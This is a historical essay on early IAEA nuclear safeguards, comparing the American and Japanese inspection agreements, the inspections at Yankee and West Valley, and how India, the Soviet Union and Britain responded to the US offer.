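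The same rule has a different effect in a country without weapons. Any country can free one batch of plutonium from inspection only by submitting another, so no country's uninspected stock can grow through the exchange. But a country whose plutonium is all under safeguards has nothing to substitute and stays without an uninspected stock, while the United States kept whatever it had. Bhabha and Emelyanov complained about this inequality of stakes, which arises here even though the rule's wording is the same for everyone.

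American officials still had a reasonable case for the rule. In *The Substitution Concept in International Safeguards*, Mahy (1968) described it on behalf of the Atomic Energy Commission as useful to both inspectors and plant operators. The IAEA monitored the same quantity of material, while the operator could keep inspectors out of a sensitive plant. If the aim was to practise measuring and guarding plutonium, one batch served about as well as another.

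### The same inspections as Japan?

Japan's transfer agreement of September 1963 is a good comparison because it was the first of its kind and came between the two American agreements. "The World and Japan" Database has the full text, titled *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963).

| Term | United States, 1962 | Japan, 1963 | United States, 1964 |
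|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors cover | Four reactors that the United States chose, and their nuclear material | Equipment and material from the United States, and what Japan makes with them | Yankee and three of the original four, and their nuclear material |
| Military use | Banned, with a research exemption | Banned, with no exemption in the text | Banned, with a wider research exemption |
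| Records, reports and inspections | 1961 rules | 1961 rules | 1961 rules and the 1964 addendum |
| Disagreement over the amount produced | No specific rule | The parties agree on an adjustment | The IAEA's figure stands in the meantime |
| Substitution at an uninspected plant at home | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalties for a breach | No specific procedure | Loss of assistance, return of supplies, suspension from the IAEA | Measures in the IAEA's statute |
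| Who pays the IAEA's costs | The IAEA | The IAEA | The IAEA |
| Length | Two years, or one for one reactor | Four years | Five years |
| Early exit | None | Six months' notice | Six months' notice |
| Inspection after exit | None | American inspection resumes | None |

Japan and the United States faced nearly the same inspections at the plant, and an inspector would have asked for much the same things at a Japanese research reactor as at Brookhaven. Japan's agreement and the 1962 American one take their rules on routine and special inspections from the same passages of the 1961 document. They require the same operating and accounting records, and their reporting requirements differ only in some details about shipments. All three agreements incorporate the same eleven of the IAEA's fourteen paragraphs on inspectors. The three omitted paragraphs include one that would have had the IAEA consult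 the country about its local laws.

Where the procedures differ, the American terms are sometimes stricter. Japan's consent was needed for any adjustment in the amount of plutonium on the IAEA's list, while from 1964 the United States had to accept the IAEA's figure until they settled the difference. This probably has more to do with the date than with the country, since the 1962 American agreement had no such rule. The date probably also explains the difference over visits without notice to large reactors. When Japan signed, the IAEA had no rules for reactors of 100 thermal megawatts or more, so any that Japan bought from the United States would have stayed under American inspection for the time being.

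The research exemption is harder to explain by date, because it appears in the American agreements of 1962 and 1964 but not in the Japanese one in between. Japan had also guaranteed in 1958 that it would not use American supplies for any military purpose, including research on atomic weapons. The IAEA might have treated published basic research in Japan just as leniently, since the agreement did not forbid such leniency, but only the United States had the exemption in writing.

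In 1965 Smyth told a congressional subcommittee that the inspection system was "identical in all cases" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965). The agreements largely support him on procedure. However, he was comparing countries that obtained material through the IAEA with countries that had transferred their bilateral safeguards to it, and he did not include the United States in the comparison.

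### Selection, coverage and exit

The United States chose which of its reactors to list, whereas Japan's list depended on what it had bought. Both countries had to notify the IAEA of every shipment that belonged on Japan's list, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The list also included any plutonium that Japan made with American fuel or equipment. Any Japanese plant that used listed material was itself listed, and therefore subject to inspection, for as long as it did so.

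This was still less than Emelyanov had predicted in 1960, when he spoke of countries opening all their plants. The agreement with the Americans would not have covered a reactor that Japan built without foreign help and ran on its own uranium. On paper, neither country had complete coverage, but Japan was buying its nuclear technology from abroad and had few plants of its own to leave out, whereas the United States had left out most of its plants.

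Japan's agreement also restricted substitution. The 1961 rules allowed any country to send inspected material to one of its own uninspected plants if it provided a substitute. Japan's agreement allowed this only at plants in other countries, and it made special arrangements for those in the United States. If Japanese plutonium went to an American plant, the Americans could offer a substitute, the IAEA's approval would "be forthcoming", and inspectors would see only the substitute. The American government used this arrangement to address Hosmer's worry that IAEA inspectors might follow foreign fuel into military plants.

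Lacking the right may have mattered little to Japan in 1963. Its *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958) with the United States, available in "The World and Japan" Database, required American consent to reprocess American fuel anywhere, even at a plant of Japan's own.

The transfer agreement placed one new duty on the United States. The safeguards and guarantees of 1958 had bound only Japan. In 1963 the United States promised not to put any plutonium it received from Japan's listed reactors and fuel to military use, and it accepted inspection of that plutonium or a substitute. The promise might have applied in practice, because the United States had an option to buy whatever plutonium Japan did not need.

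The largest difference was what happened when a country left. The United States and Japan could each end their agreements with the IAEA on six months' notice. If the United States left, inspection of its reactors stopped, but if Japan left, the American inspectors came back, because the United States had only suspended its own rights while the IAEA was doing the work. Under the 1958 agreement, the United States could review the designs of Japanese reactors and send its own staff to every place they needed to see. It could also require Japan to keep surplus plutonium in a store that the Americans had chosen, and take back what it had supplied if Japan broke the rules. Charles Thomas of the State Department confirmed to Hosmer in 1965 that the United States could end a transfer agreement and resume its own inspections if it was unhappy with the IAEA.

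Letting the 1958 agreement expire might not have freed Japan from safeguards either. Joseph Hennessey, the Atomic Energy Commission's general counsel, testified that safeguards continued to apply after such agreements expired. He knew of no country that had disputed this, and Brazil had just accepted it in writing as its agreement was about to lapse. John Conway, the Joint Committee's executive director, still thought the gap between agreements raised "a real legal question". Nobody had to answer it for Japan at this stage, because a protocol of February 1968, listed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963), extended the transfer agreement.

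An American official could reply that none of these differences depended on who had nuclear weapons, which none of the three agreements mention. Japan had accepted its terms in return for supplies that could include 2,700 kilograms of uranium-235. The United States had received nothing from the IAEA, so it had nothing to return. Myron Kratzer of the Atomic Energy Commission pointed out at the 1965 hearings that any member could offer its own reactors for inspection. Under the 1961 rules, a country without nuclear weapons that made such an offer could have asked for the same terms as the Americans, including the choice of reactors, a fixed period and substitution at home.

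This defends the form of the system well and shows that Bhabha had not conceded too much about the rules, but it is less convincing about their effect. A country could volunteer only a plant that was not already under safeguards, and most countries with one or two reactors had imported them. In theory, any country with an independent nuclear industry could choose what inspectors saw and send them home afterwards. In the early 1960s, those were mostly the countries with nuclear weapons and a few others, such as Canada.

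### What the texts leave open

The agreements limited what inspectors could do, but inspectors may have done less than the agreements allowed. The inspection frequencies were maximums, and the 1961 rules let the IAEA make fewer visits if it thought fewer were enough. Inspectors may never have used a right to arrive unannounced. The United States also had the right to exchange Yankee's plutonium, but nothing in the agreement shows that it ever did.

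Officials could also interpret inspectors' broad powers narrowly. The IAEA's statute gives inspectors access at all times to all places, data and people that their work requires. Buchler, an IAEA official, described a policy of having them check only the safeguards conditions in each agreement, although the statute would have let them check the agreement's other conditions too. Inspectors who followed that policy everywhere would have treated countries alike, but they would have done less than the statute alone suggests.

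Every inspected country could reject an inspector, but this right could be easier for some countries to use than for others. At the 1965 hearings, Representative Melvin Price described an Israeli press report that Israel feared unfriendly people at the IAEA might propose one unacceptable inspector after another, forcing it to keep refusing in public. Smyth replied that the IAEA sounded out governments informally before it proposed anyone. The agreements of 1962 to 1964 did not include that precaution, and a small country with hostile neighbours depended on it far more than the United States did.

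## What the inspectors did, 1962 to 1967

The agreements capped the number of visits at three of the five American reactors and let inspectors into the other two at any time. In the spring of 1965 Congress asked how much the IAEA had used these rights. Myron Kratzer could not give all the numbers when he testified in April, so John Hall, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's international work, sent them to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 11 May. His figures add up to 23 inspections since June 1962.

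### Visits made and visits allowed

| Reactor | Inspections by May 1965 | Months under agreement | Routine inspections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental Boiling Water Reactor | 3 | 12 | 4 a year |
| Brookhaven medical reactor | 5 | 33 | 2 a year under the first agreement |
| Brookhaven graphite reactor | 7 | 33 | At any time |
| Piqua | 5 | 33 | 2 a year |
| Yankee | 3 | 9 | At any time |

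The months in the table exclude June and July 1964, which fell between the agreements. The IAEA's annual report for 1963–64 confirms that the first agreement had expired, so the agency had no right to inspect any American reactor in those months.

Where the agreements limited the number of visits, inspectors made nearly as many as they were allowed. They made three of the four visits allowed at the Experimental Boiling Water Reactor. At Piqua, they were allowed four visits under the first agreement and two more in the first year of the second, and they made five in all. The IAEA's *Annual Report of the Board of Governors to the General Conference* (1968) lists a limit of one routine inspection a year for the medical reactor, so its limit may have fallen in 1964. If the lower limit applied from the start of the second agreement, inspectors made every visit allowed there. Hall did not separate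 routine inspections from any special ones, so the comparison is approximate.

Inspectors made much less use of the right to come at any time. They visited the graphite reactor about once every five months. Even the ordinary scale's maximum of six visits a year would have allowed sixteen in the same period. The gap was wider at Yankee, which made 100 kilograms. The IAEA's scale allowed one visit for every five kilograms before it gave way to unlimited access. Extended to Yankee's output, it would have allowed about twenty visits a year, or fifteen in nine months. Inspectors made three visits in those nine months.

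The number of visits doesn't show that they inspected Yankee badly, because the scale set maximums and visits could differ greatly in effort. Under the definition in its 1968 report, the IAEA counted one inspection for each report its inspectors wrote, regardless of how many took part or how long they stayed. One person's morning at a small reactor counted the same as two months' work by a large team. Atomic Energy Commission staff observed in 1965 that governments had come to treat frequency as the main measure of how intensive inspection was, although the thoroughness of each visit might matter as much.

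### The surprise visits to Yankee

Two of the three inspections at Yankee came without warning to the government or the plant's managers. Glenn Seaborg told the Joint Committee that this showed how seriously the IAEA took its work. An inspector from Argentina made the second surprise visit alone. He "just showed up one morning at the Yankee plant", as Henry Smyth put it, and neither Smyth nor Kratzer knew what happened next. The Atomic Energy Commission promptly learned that he was there and could have sent someone to join him, as long as this did not delay him, but it sent no one.

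Surprise inspections matter because a plant's managers can plan around a visit they expect. They might remove material the day after an inspector leaves and have weeks to prepare a cover story before the next visit. If an inspector could arrive any day, the managers must always have that story ready.

On most other visits the commission sent its own safeguards staff along. Kratzer said they went because the inspections were "something of a demonstration project" and they wanted to see how the IAEA worked and pick up ideas, not because of a lack of trust. They could use those ideas immediately, since American inspectors were still doing the same job in countries that had not yet transferred their agreements. The commission had already adopted the IAEA's criteria for deciding how often to inspect abroad. But the practice also made the American visits an easy case for the inspectors, because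 escorts in a country with something to hide would not have been there to learn.

In April 1965 Smyth listed just eleven inspectors in the whole inspectorate, each from a different country, including the Soviet Union, Hungary, Burma and Pakistan. They usually made the first visit to a plant as a team, and sometimes one of them returned alone to check. Smyth thought they were competent but short of certain skills, especially accountancy.

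### What an inspector checks at a power reactor

In a paper of February 1965, the commission's staff explained that a government could cheat at a reactor in two ways. It could remove declared fuel, before or after use. Or it could put in undeclared uranium, let some of it turn into plutonium and take it out again. The second method is harder to detect from the accounts, because all the declared fuel is still in place. Inspectors also had to assume that the plant's managers might be helping their government by keeping false books.

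In a second paper, in July 1965, the commission described how its own inspectors worked abroad. They had mostly visited research reactors, but much of the routine carries over to a power plant:

1. Before leaving, the inspector compares the country's reports with independent records of what suppliers have shipped to it, and lists any differences.
2. At the plant, the inspector checks the operator's books against those reports and asks about the differences and any losses.
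3. The inspector counts the fresh fuel in storage and compares the serial numbers with the shipping papers. A portable gamma-ray spectrometer, which identifies materials by their radiation, can confirm that selected pieces contain enriched uranium.
4. The inspector counts the spent fuel in its pool. Fuel that has been in a running reactor gives off a faint blue light in water, called Cherenkov radiation, which a dummy would not.
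5. The inspector cannot count the fuel inside a running power reactor, and so looks for signs of how hard it has been working. One is the main power meter. Another is the cooling water: its flow, multiplied by its rise in temperature and its heat capacity, gives the reactor's heat output. Charts of past readings show whether the output has changed.
6. If inspectors have put seals on the reactor, they check that nobody has broken them.
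7. Months or years later, a chemical plant dissolves the spent fuel, and its analysis shows how much plutonium the reactor really made.

The commission did not include seals in its description of its own inspections, but according to its February paper, the IAEA had placed some at Yankee. Seals suited Yankee because it was a pressurised water reactor, which had to be shut down and have its heavy lid removed before anyone could change the fuel. If the seals kept the lid closed, unbroken seals would mean that no declared fuel had come out since the last visit and no undeclared uranium had gone in. The inspector would not need to know exactly how much plutonium was inside. This is probably the best defence of the small number of visits to Yankee, though it does not cover the fuel in storage.

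The other checks were weaker than they appear in the list. The power meter and the instruments that measured the cooling water belonged to the operator, who could tamper with them. Engineers were trying to make tamper-proof instruments but finding it difficult. The IAEA's inspectors also lacked portable gamma-ray spectrometers, which their American colleagues already had. By the IAEA's own account, its inspectors first used them in the year that ended in June 1968. Until then, an inspector at Yankee could count the fresh fuel and read its serial numbers but had no spectrometer to check what was inside, and the fuel was too expensive to cut open for a sample.

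### How much plutonium Yankee made

To make a rough estimate of a reactor's plutonium, engineers start with the heat it produces, measured in megawatt-days. A megawatt-day is one megawatt of heat for one day. Yankee produced 600 megawatts of heat at full power, so a full year at that level would have produced 600 × 365, or 219,000 megawatt-days.

The IAEA's 1961 rules imply that a graphite reactor makes roughly three-quarters of a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. At that rate Yankee would have made about 165 kilograms a year. Seaborg's figure was more than 100 kilograms, and the IAEA's 1967 article *More Experience in Safeguards* gives about 100.

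Part of the difference may come from assuming that the plant never stopped. When the United States offered Yankee for inspection, Time reported that the plant had generated more than a billion kilowatt-hours of electricity the year before. Yankee turned 600 megawatts of heat into about 175 of electricity, so a billion kilowatt-hours would have taken roughly 143,000 megawatt-days of heat, or 65 per cent of the maximum. At the same rate, the plant would have made about 107 kilograms.

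This agrees with the official figure more closely than the method justifies. Yankee used enriched uranium fuel and ordinary water as coolant, and such reactors generally make less plutonium for the same heat than graphite reactors running on natural uranium. Seaborg also spoke of what Yankee was capable of making, which suggests a full year at full power. In that case, 100 kilograms implies only 0.46 grams per megawatt-day. The calculation confirms the approximate size of the official figure, but it could be off by a few tens of kilograms.

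An inspector with the plant's design and operating records could make a much better estimate, but even a small error was serious for a reactor of Yankee's size. An error of 5 per cent in a year's plutonium would be five kilograms, nearly enough for a bomb like the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Piqua had about a thirteenth of Yankee's heat output, so at the same rate it would have made under eight kilograms a year, and the same error would be less than 400 grams. Under its rules, the IAEA aimed to keep the measuring error between visits to 0.2 kilograms. Yankee could make about 25 kilograms between quarterly visits, so inspectors would have had to measure the plutonium to within 0.8 per cent. The commission's staff conceded that nobody could convert power readings into plutonium figures with high precision.

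At the smaller research reactors, inspectors could rely much more on counting the fuel, which was often visible through the water. Removing much of it would often stop the reactor from working. Smyth told Congress that almost all the IAEA's experience before Yankee came from very low-power reactors, and that the real test would come in the next four or five years, with big power plants.

### Following the fuel to West Valley

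The plutonium was fairly easy to watch while it stayed in Yankee's fuel, because it was inside large, intensely radioactive objects that inspectors could count. It became harder to watch once a chemical plant dissolved the fuel, because someone could then draw off the liquid containing it a little at a time.

The IAEA extended its rules to reprocessing plants in 1966, the year Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company, opened one near West Valley, New York. When the plant was due to process ten tons of Yankee fuel in the summer of 1967, the United States let the inspectors follow the fuel, though it could have used its right of substitution to keep them out. Smyth had hoped this would become possible once private plants existed.

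According to Sharpe (1968), *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N. Y*, the inspectors stayed from 27 July to 23 September 1967, and work on the Yankee fuel began on 8 August. The IAEA's annual report and Downing both give a team of ten. The agency's 1967 article gives eleven staff of nine nationalities, which may include someone who was not an inspector. The inspectors watched the key operations continuously. Sharpe, who worked for the IAEA, writes that they wanted independently verified figures for what went in, what came out and what was lost as waste. They also had to make sure all the fuel entered the process and no plutonium left by an unofficial route.

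The accounting depends on one sum:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + inputs) − (closing stock + products + measured waste)

The difference would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nobody had stolen anything. In practice it never is, so inspectors have to judge whether it is too large to blame on measurement error. Operators calculated the plutonium input by multiplying the volume of dissolved fuel in a tank by the concentration of plutonium in a sample. They measured the volume with a water manometer, a simple pressure gauge, and the concentration with a mass spectrometer. For the waste, they counted the alpha particles it gave off and had to assume which forms of plutonium it contained.

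Closing stock was the hardest figure in the accounts to measure. *Nuclear Materials Management at Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc* (Suda, 1967), written from the operator's side, reports that relatively large amounts of material were inside the equipment at any moment and that staff had to make many of their measurements by remote control. The plant processed fuel in separate lots and often took stock at the end of one. In the middle of a lot, missing plutonium would have been hard to tell from plutonium still in the pipes. Inspectors could therefore close the accounts properly only when a lot was finished, and until then they had to rely on watching the process.

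The final difference was less than 0.3 per cent of the throughput. The IAEA did not publish the weight of plutonium, but for 100 kilograms, about a year's output from Yankee, 0.3 per cent would be 300 grams, far less than a bomb needs. That was a good result for a first attempt, but the same percentage would be less reassuring at a larger plant. In the 1970s American companies built one at Barnwell, South Carolina, to process five tonnes of fuel a day for at least 200 days a year, though it closed without entering commercial service. If that fuel had contained 1 per cent plutonium, 0.3 per cent of a year's throughput would have been 30 kilograms, enough for five bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

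It is also unclear how independent the figures were. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) says that inspectors at West Valley mostly watched the operator's measurements and recorded their own readings from the operator's instruments. If an instrument was wrong, or someone had adjusted it, the inspectors would have copied the error. The paper is not reliable on every detail, since it dates the first inspection to 1969, the year of the second. But its account fits the IAEA's, which describes close attention to the work in the plant's laboratory and mentions no separate analysis by the agency. The small difference shows only that the operator's figures were consistent with one another, which falls short of the independent verification Sharpe wanted.

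Ehinger and Johnson's main lesson was that inspectors needed more measurements of their own. The plant had been running for more than a year when the inspectors arrived, so they could not ask for equipment to be included in its design. At early plants like this one, bits of undissolved fuel, which could contain plutonium, also got into the samples, and analyzing only the liquid would miss them. Some of the plant's customers began sending diluted samples to their own laboratories to check the bill, and the IAEA later adopted the method.

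Sharpe also saw a problem in the agreement itself, which made inspectors responsible for the plutonium but let them check the uranium only as far as their work on the plutonium required. He thought this restriction was artificial and made the exercise less like a normal inspection.

The separated plutonium went to a bonded store at Hanford, Washington, where inspectors continued to check it from time to time. The United States also made plutonium for weapons at Hanford, so the IAEA was now inspecting a small stock inside a military complex. The U.S. Department of Energy says that some plutonium from Yankee's fuel became a reference material for checking measurements, and that it probably came through West Valley.

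### A field laboratory and a demonstration

American officials had wanted the offer to give the IAEA a place to practise, and it largely did. Until 1964, the other reactors under the agency's inspection were so weak that they taught inspectors little. The one in Finland had an output of 0.25 thermal megawatts, and the IAEA's 1968 list allows it no routine inspections. Inspectors first visited Japan in May 1964, after they had already worked at Piqua and Brookhaven. Yankee was the first plant under the rules for large reactors, and West Valley was the first under the rules for reprocessing. The agency had no formal training course for new inspectors until June 1969, according to the IAEA's *Annual Report of the Board of Governors to the General Conference* (1969), so for most of the decade they learned mainly on the job.

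The IAEA also applied what it had learned at West Valley. Its inspectors returned there in May 1969 to follow another twenty tons of Yankee fuel, and the agency gave the plant's operator an $18,000 contract for work on measuring plutonium.

But inspectors at a cooperative plant learn more about routine than about detecting theft. The United States had no reason to steal plutonium from Yankee, since it made as much as it wanted elsewhere, so the 23 inspections provide almost no evidence of whether inspectors would have caught a theft. To estimate that, someone has to divert material, or pretend to, and see how often the inspectors notice. The commission could have hidden a few fuel elements or altered a set of books as a test, but neither its testimony nor the IAEA's reports mention such a test. The commission's own staff wrote in 1965 that there was no clear-cut technical answer to how effective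 safeguards were.

The inspections were a useful demonstration to other governments. The United States had let a foreign inspector enter one of its largest nuclear power plants without notice and do his work, and Smyth knew of no problems at any plant the IAEA had inspected. This supported the American claim that inspection did not unduly infringe sovereignty.

The visits are also evidence against the Czechoslovak delegate's prediction in 1960 that inspectors would go easier on advanced countries. By April 1965 the IAEA had visited some twenty plants in eleven countries, including preparatory visits, and five of the plants were American. In the year to June 1968 it made only 31 inspections, in sixteen countries. By comparison, 23 inspections at American reactors in less than three years was a lot. The American reactors were inspected this often mostly because of their size, in line with the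 rules.

However, confidentiality rules kept most outsiders from seeing this evidence. The IAEA's annual reports gave the early American visits a few lines, and the full count became public only because a congressman had asked for it. Specialists learned more. In April 1968 the agency invited eight experts to Vienna to discuss how to inspect reprocessing plants, using what it had learned so far. They included one from India and one from the Soviet Union, the two countries that had led the opposition to the system in 1960.

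## How other governments responded

The United States announced the Yankee offer at the disarmament talks in Geneva, to a smaller audience than at the IAEA but one that included the rival nuclear powers. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament had seats for five NATO countries, five Soviet-bloc countries and eight non-aligned countries, including India, but France refused to take part. On 5 March 1964 Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the committee that he wanted other nuclear powers to follow the American example, and whether they did is a better test of the offer than what delegates said about it.

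### The announcement in Geneva

Fisher was explaining a message President Johnson had sent in January. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Seventy-Second Meeting* (1964), Johnson wanted the major nuclear powers to accept "the same inspection they recommend for other States" at an increasing number of their civil plants. McCone had said nothing like this when he offered the first four reactors in 1960. The American government now said it wanted equal treatment, though Fisher did not say how many plants would be inspected or when.

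He said the United States was offering Yankee to help the IAEA work out how to inspect large reactors and to set an example to the other nuclear powers. He urged them, and "in particular" the Soviet Union, to open some of their own large civil reactors to inspection. If the Soviet Union did so, the two countries could discuss adding more plants on both sides. But the United States would invite the inspectors to Yankee "whether or not other States reciprocate".

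Time reported that the inspections would be permanent. The word "permanent" does not appear in the record of Fisher's speech, and the agreement that the United States signed in June ran for five years. An official may have used the word in a briefing, or the reporter may have taken "whether or not" to mean "for good". Fisher had promised only that the offer did not depend on the Soviet reply, which did not rule out a time limit.

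His speech also treated the two groups of countries differently. He proposed an international agreement that would extend safeguards to an increasing number of civil plants in every country receiving nuclear help. For the nuclear powers he described only invitations, which each government could issue when it liked. According to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret history, Fisher's agency proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons on 20 May 1964, eleven weeks after the speech. It offered two alternative versions, both requiring countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on their civil activities. The history mentions no matching duty for the nuclear powers.

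Other governments said little about the Yankee offer at first. Four delegates spoke after Fisher that morning. Sir Paul Mason, for Britain, said that everyone would want to study the proposals carefully, and then turned to a quarrel with the Soviet foreign minister. The Mexican delegate did not mention the proposals. The Brazilian called the peaceful use of atomic energy a very interesting subject and talked about military budgets. Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, spoke at length about military budgets and foreign troops and ignored the reactor. He may have had no instructions yet. By the end of the week, the only Soviet comment that Time could find was his remark that this was a very difficult subject and that "we are very sensitive about controls."

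Tsarapkin had not refused, and his government had already become somewhat more supportive of inspection. Eight days before Fisher spoke, the IAEA's Board had voted unanimously to extend its rules to large reactors, and Fisher thanked the Soviet Union for its co-operation. The Soviet Union now supported a system that Emelyanov had attacked in 1960 for dividing the world into inspecting and inspected countries, but it did not become an inspected country itself. In April 1965 Smyth told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the IAEA had made no inspections behind the Iron Curtain. No reactor there used material supplied through the agency, so those countries had no obligation to let inspectors in.

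### India's answer

India replied to the American offers at the IAEA's General Conference in September 1964. According to an old news report reprinted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2014), its delegates pointed out that the United States and other countries had submitted a number of reactors but that many others still needed inspection. India wanted plants in the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain brought into the system. The newspaper was hardly friendly to India, since the same report describes India and Israel as known to be trying to become nuclear powers. But there is little reason to doubt the account, because India had made a very similar argument in 1960.

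Adding Yankee had raised the heat output of the American reactors under inspection almost tenfold. This did not answer India's objection, which was about the reactors that the United States had left out. India and Israel also repeated that inspection would weaken their political independence, and the United States could not disprove this by opening more of its own reactors to inspection.

India was more accommodating in its actions than in its statements. A year earlier it had negotiated to buy two American power reactors, with a total output of 380 megawatts of electricity, for a station at Tarapur, near Bombay. The terms came before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1963. India agreed in principle to let the IAEA take over inspection of the station from the Americans once the agency had suitable rules for large reactors. If the two governments could not agree on the handover,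 either could end the supply agreement. India also wanted the Americans to keep some part in inspection during a trial period for the IAEA's new rules, which suggests it distrusted the agency at least as much as the United States.

This was a real concession, because India had argued in 1960 against any safeguards on equipment. It came six months before the Yankee offer. IAEA inspectors had been visiting the first American reactors since the previous year, so that earlier example could have had some influence. But the more obvious reason for India to agree was that the United States was offering a loan of up to $80 million and enriched uranium for 25 years, for a region that was short of electricity and far from the Indian coalfields.

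### The question in Congress

On 29 April 1965, almost fourteen months after Fisher's speech, Representative William Bates of Massachusetts, Yankee's home state, asked Kratzer at a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearing what the United States had got in return. Specifically, he asked which other countries had voluntarily offered their own reactors.

Kratzer said that "up to this time none" of the other governments had agreed to open their plants to inspection. The United States had asked several, and he thought some, though not all, were likely to agree. Bates wanted to know about results. He said he liked "a little quid pro quo", and that if the Americans were going to open their plants, he would like to see others opened too.

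Fisher and Bates had different ideas about the offer's purpose. Making the offer conditional on Soviet agreement would have let Moscow block an exercise that the IAEA needed anyway. But because the United States asked for nothing in return, other governments lost nothing by declining to follow its example.

Kratzer's "none" is less damning than it sounds, because few countries had uninspected reactors to offer for inspection. Many of the IAEA's eighty or so members had no reactor and no immediate prospect of one. But the few that could have made an offer included the nuclear powers, whose plants mattered most to the critics.

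### Britain and Bradwell

On 16 June 1965, seven weeks after the hearing, Britain became the first country to follow. Lord Chalfont, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that the government would negotiate with the IAEA to place the Bradwell nuclear power station in Essex under safeguards. He said that Bradwell would be the largest installation in the world under the system and that he hoped other countries would take similar steps (Hansard, 1965). Lord Kennet, who had asked the question, urged the government to publicise "this excellent decision", and Chalfont said he also hoped it would receive adequate publicity.

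The negotiations took a year. Britain and the IAEA signed on 20 June 1966, and the agreement took effect on 1 September, according to the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agreements for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1966). Its main terms resembled those for Yankee. Britain chose the station, the agreement ran for five years, and either side could end it on six months' notice. Inspectors had access at all times, and the agency could base some of them in the country. The British terms were stricter in that they contained no exemption for military research and required Britain to settle arrangements with the IAEA before moving inspected material to an uninspected British plant.

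Bradwell was also harder to inspect. Its two reactors each produced 538 thermal megawatts and held 20,000 fuel elements, according to the IAEA's *More Important Safeguards Developments*. Operators could refuel reactors of this type while they were running, so a seal on the lid, which helped at Yankee, would not have been enough. The agency put the station's output at about a kilogram of plutonium a day at full power. A rough rate of three-quarters of a gram per megawatt-day gives about 0.8 kilograms for the station's 1,076 megawatts. Either figure is around three times what Yankee could make.

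Britain's offer to open its Bradwell station to inspection is the best evidence that the American example worked. Britain had nuclear weapons, Bradwell was a large civil station, and the offer came after Fisher's appeal and Kratzer's conversations. Ronald Hope-Jones, who signed for Britain, gave much the same reasons as the Americans had. He said that inspectors would gain experience and that others would see that constant access did not stop a station from running efficiently.

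Britain, however, hardly needed convincing. It had helped the Americans plan the campaign for the first rules in 1960 and had argued for them in the debate. Chalfont presented Bradwell as part of a general policy of developing the system and did not mention Yankee in his statement. The American example may have suggested the form or timing of the British gesture. The Soviet Union, the country Fisher had named, offered none of its reactors in these years. At the Bradwell signing, Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, said he expected the agreement to have a psychological effect and to help break down old prejudices about sovereignty, but he had no results to report.

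### The spread of transfer agreements

Far more governments accepted IAEA inspectors at plants they had bought abroad. By April 1965 the United States had concluded transfer agreements with twelve countries: Argentina, Austria, Greece, Iran, Japan, Norway, the Philippines, Portugal, South Africa, Taiwan (as the Republic of China), Thailand and Vietnam. Five more had received American material or equipment through the IAEA, which made inspection automatic. Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that twenty of America's partners had accepted the agency's safeguards, a count that included those that had agreed but not yet signed.

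Five of the twelve governments (Japan, Norway, Portugal, Thailand and Vietnam) were among the eight that had already said in 1960, at American request, that they favoured talks on a transfer. None of the twelve belonged to the Soviet bloc or was a prominent opponent of the rules, as Indonesia and the United Arab Republic were. Among the twenty, India and Yugoslavia had voted against the rules in 1960. India later accepted inspection to get the Tarapur nuclear power station, and Yugoslavia accepted it along with supplies.

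A government could sign an agreement that left out some of its reactors. Israel's agreement covered a five-megawatt reactor at Nahal Soreq. Kratzer told Bates that Israel had another reactor, of about twenty megawatts, in the Negev desert, which the agreement did not cover.

Other suppliers were also beginning to transfer their inspections to the IAEA. Hansard lists an agreement between Britain, Denmark and the IAEA signed on 23 June 1965, a week after the Bradwell announcement. Canada made its first transfer a year later, with Japan. The original Canadian agreement was unusual because each government could inspect any plants and material in the other country that the deal affected. This answered the complaint about buyers and sellers more directly than opening Yankee did, since the seller took on the same duties as the buyer under the same contract. Canada probably found this easier to accept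 because it had no weapons plants to protect.

By the end of June 1966, according to the IAEA, the agency had 29 agreements with 25 countries, covering 55 reactors with a combined thermal capacity of 2,500 megawatts. The two reactors at Bradwell and the four American reactors still under agreement, all volunteered by nuclear-armed countries, accounted for about 1,745 of those megawatts, or 70 per cent. The other 49 reactors averaged only about 15 megawatts each.

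India could have accepted this calculation and kept its view, because Britain and the United States had each left out most of their plants, while a small country might have its only reactor under inspection. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that the inspectors spent their time only on weak countries.

The votes on the rules had changed too. The Board unanimously approved a revised version in February 1965, on the 25th according to the treaty text from the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1965). Thomas, of the State Department, warned Congress that there had still been disagreement about the revision. But 23 countries had been able to take part in drafting it, and Smyth noted with some surprise that at least twenty usually attended and argued reasonably.

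### What changed their minds?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1962 | The agreement on the first four American reactors takes effect |
| January 1963 | The State Department tells Congress of a "strenuous effort" to transfer inspections to the IAEA |
| June 1963 | The Board provisionally approves rules for large reactors |
| September 1963 | Japan signs the first transfer agreement; India's Tarapur terms reach Congress |
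| February 1964 | The Board gives final approval to the rules for large reactors |
| March 1964 | Fisher announces the Yankee offer |
| June 1964 | President Johnson approves changes to six supply agreements |
| February 1965 | The Board provisionally approves the revised rules |
| April 1965 | Twelve transfer agreements are complete |
| June 1965 | Britain offers Bradwell |

The Yankee offer did not cause the Japanese transfer, India's concession or the unanimous vote of February 1964, because all three came before it. It also does not seem to have started the transfers that followed, since Fisher said in the speech announcing Yankee that the United States was already negotiating with several other partners.

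The agreement on the first four reactors is harder to rule out as a cause, because it came before everything else in the table. But so did many other things, including the first IAEA rules, so the timing is not evidence that the agreement caused what followed.

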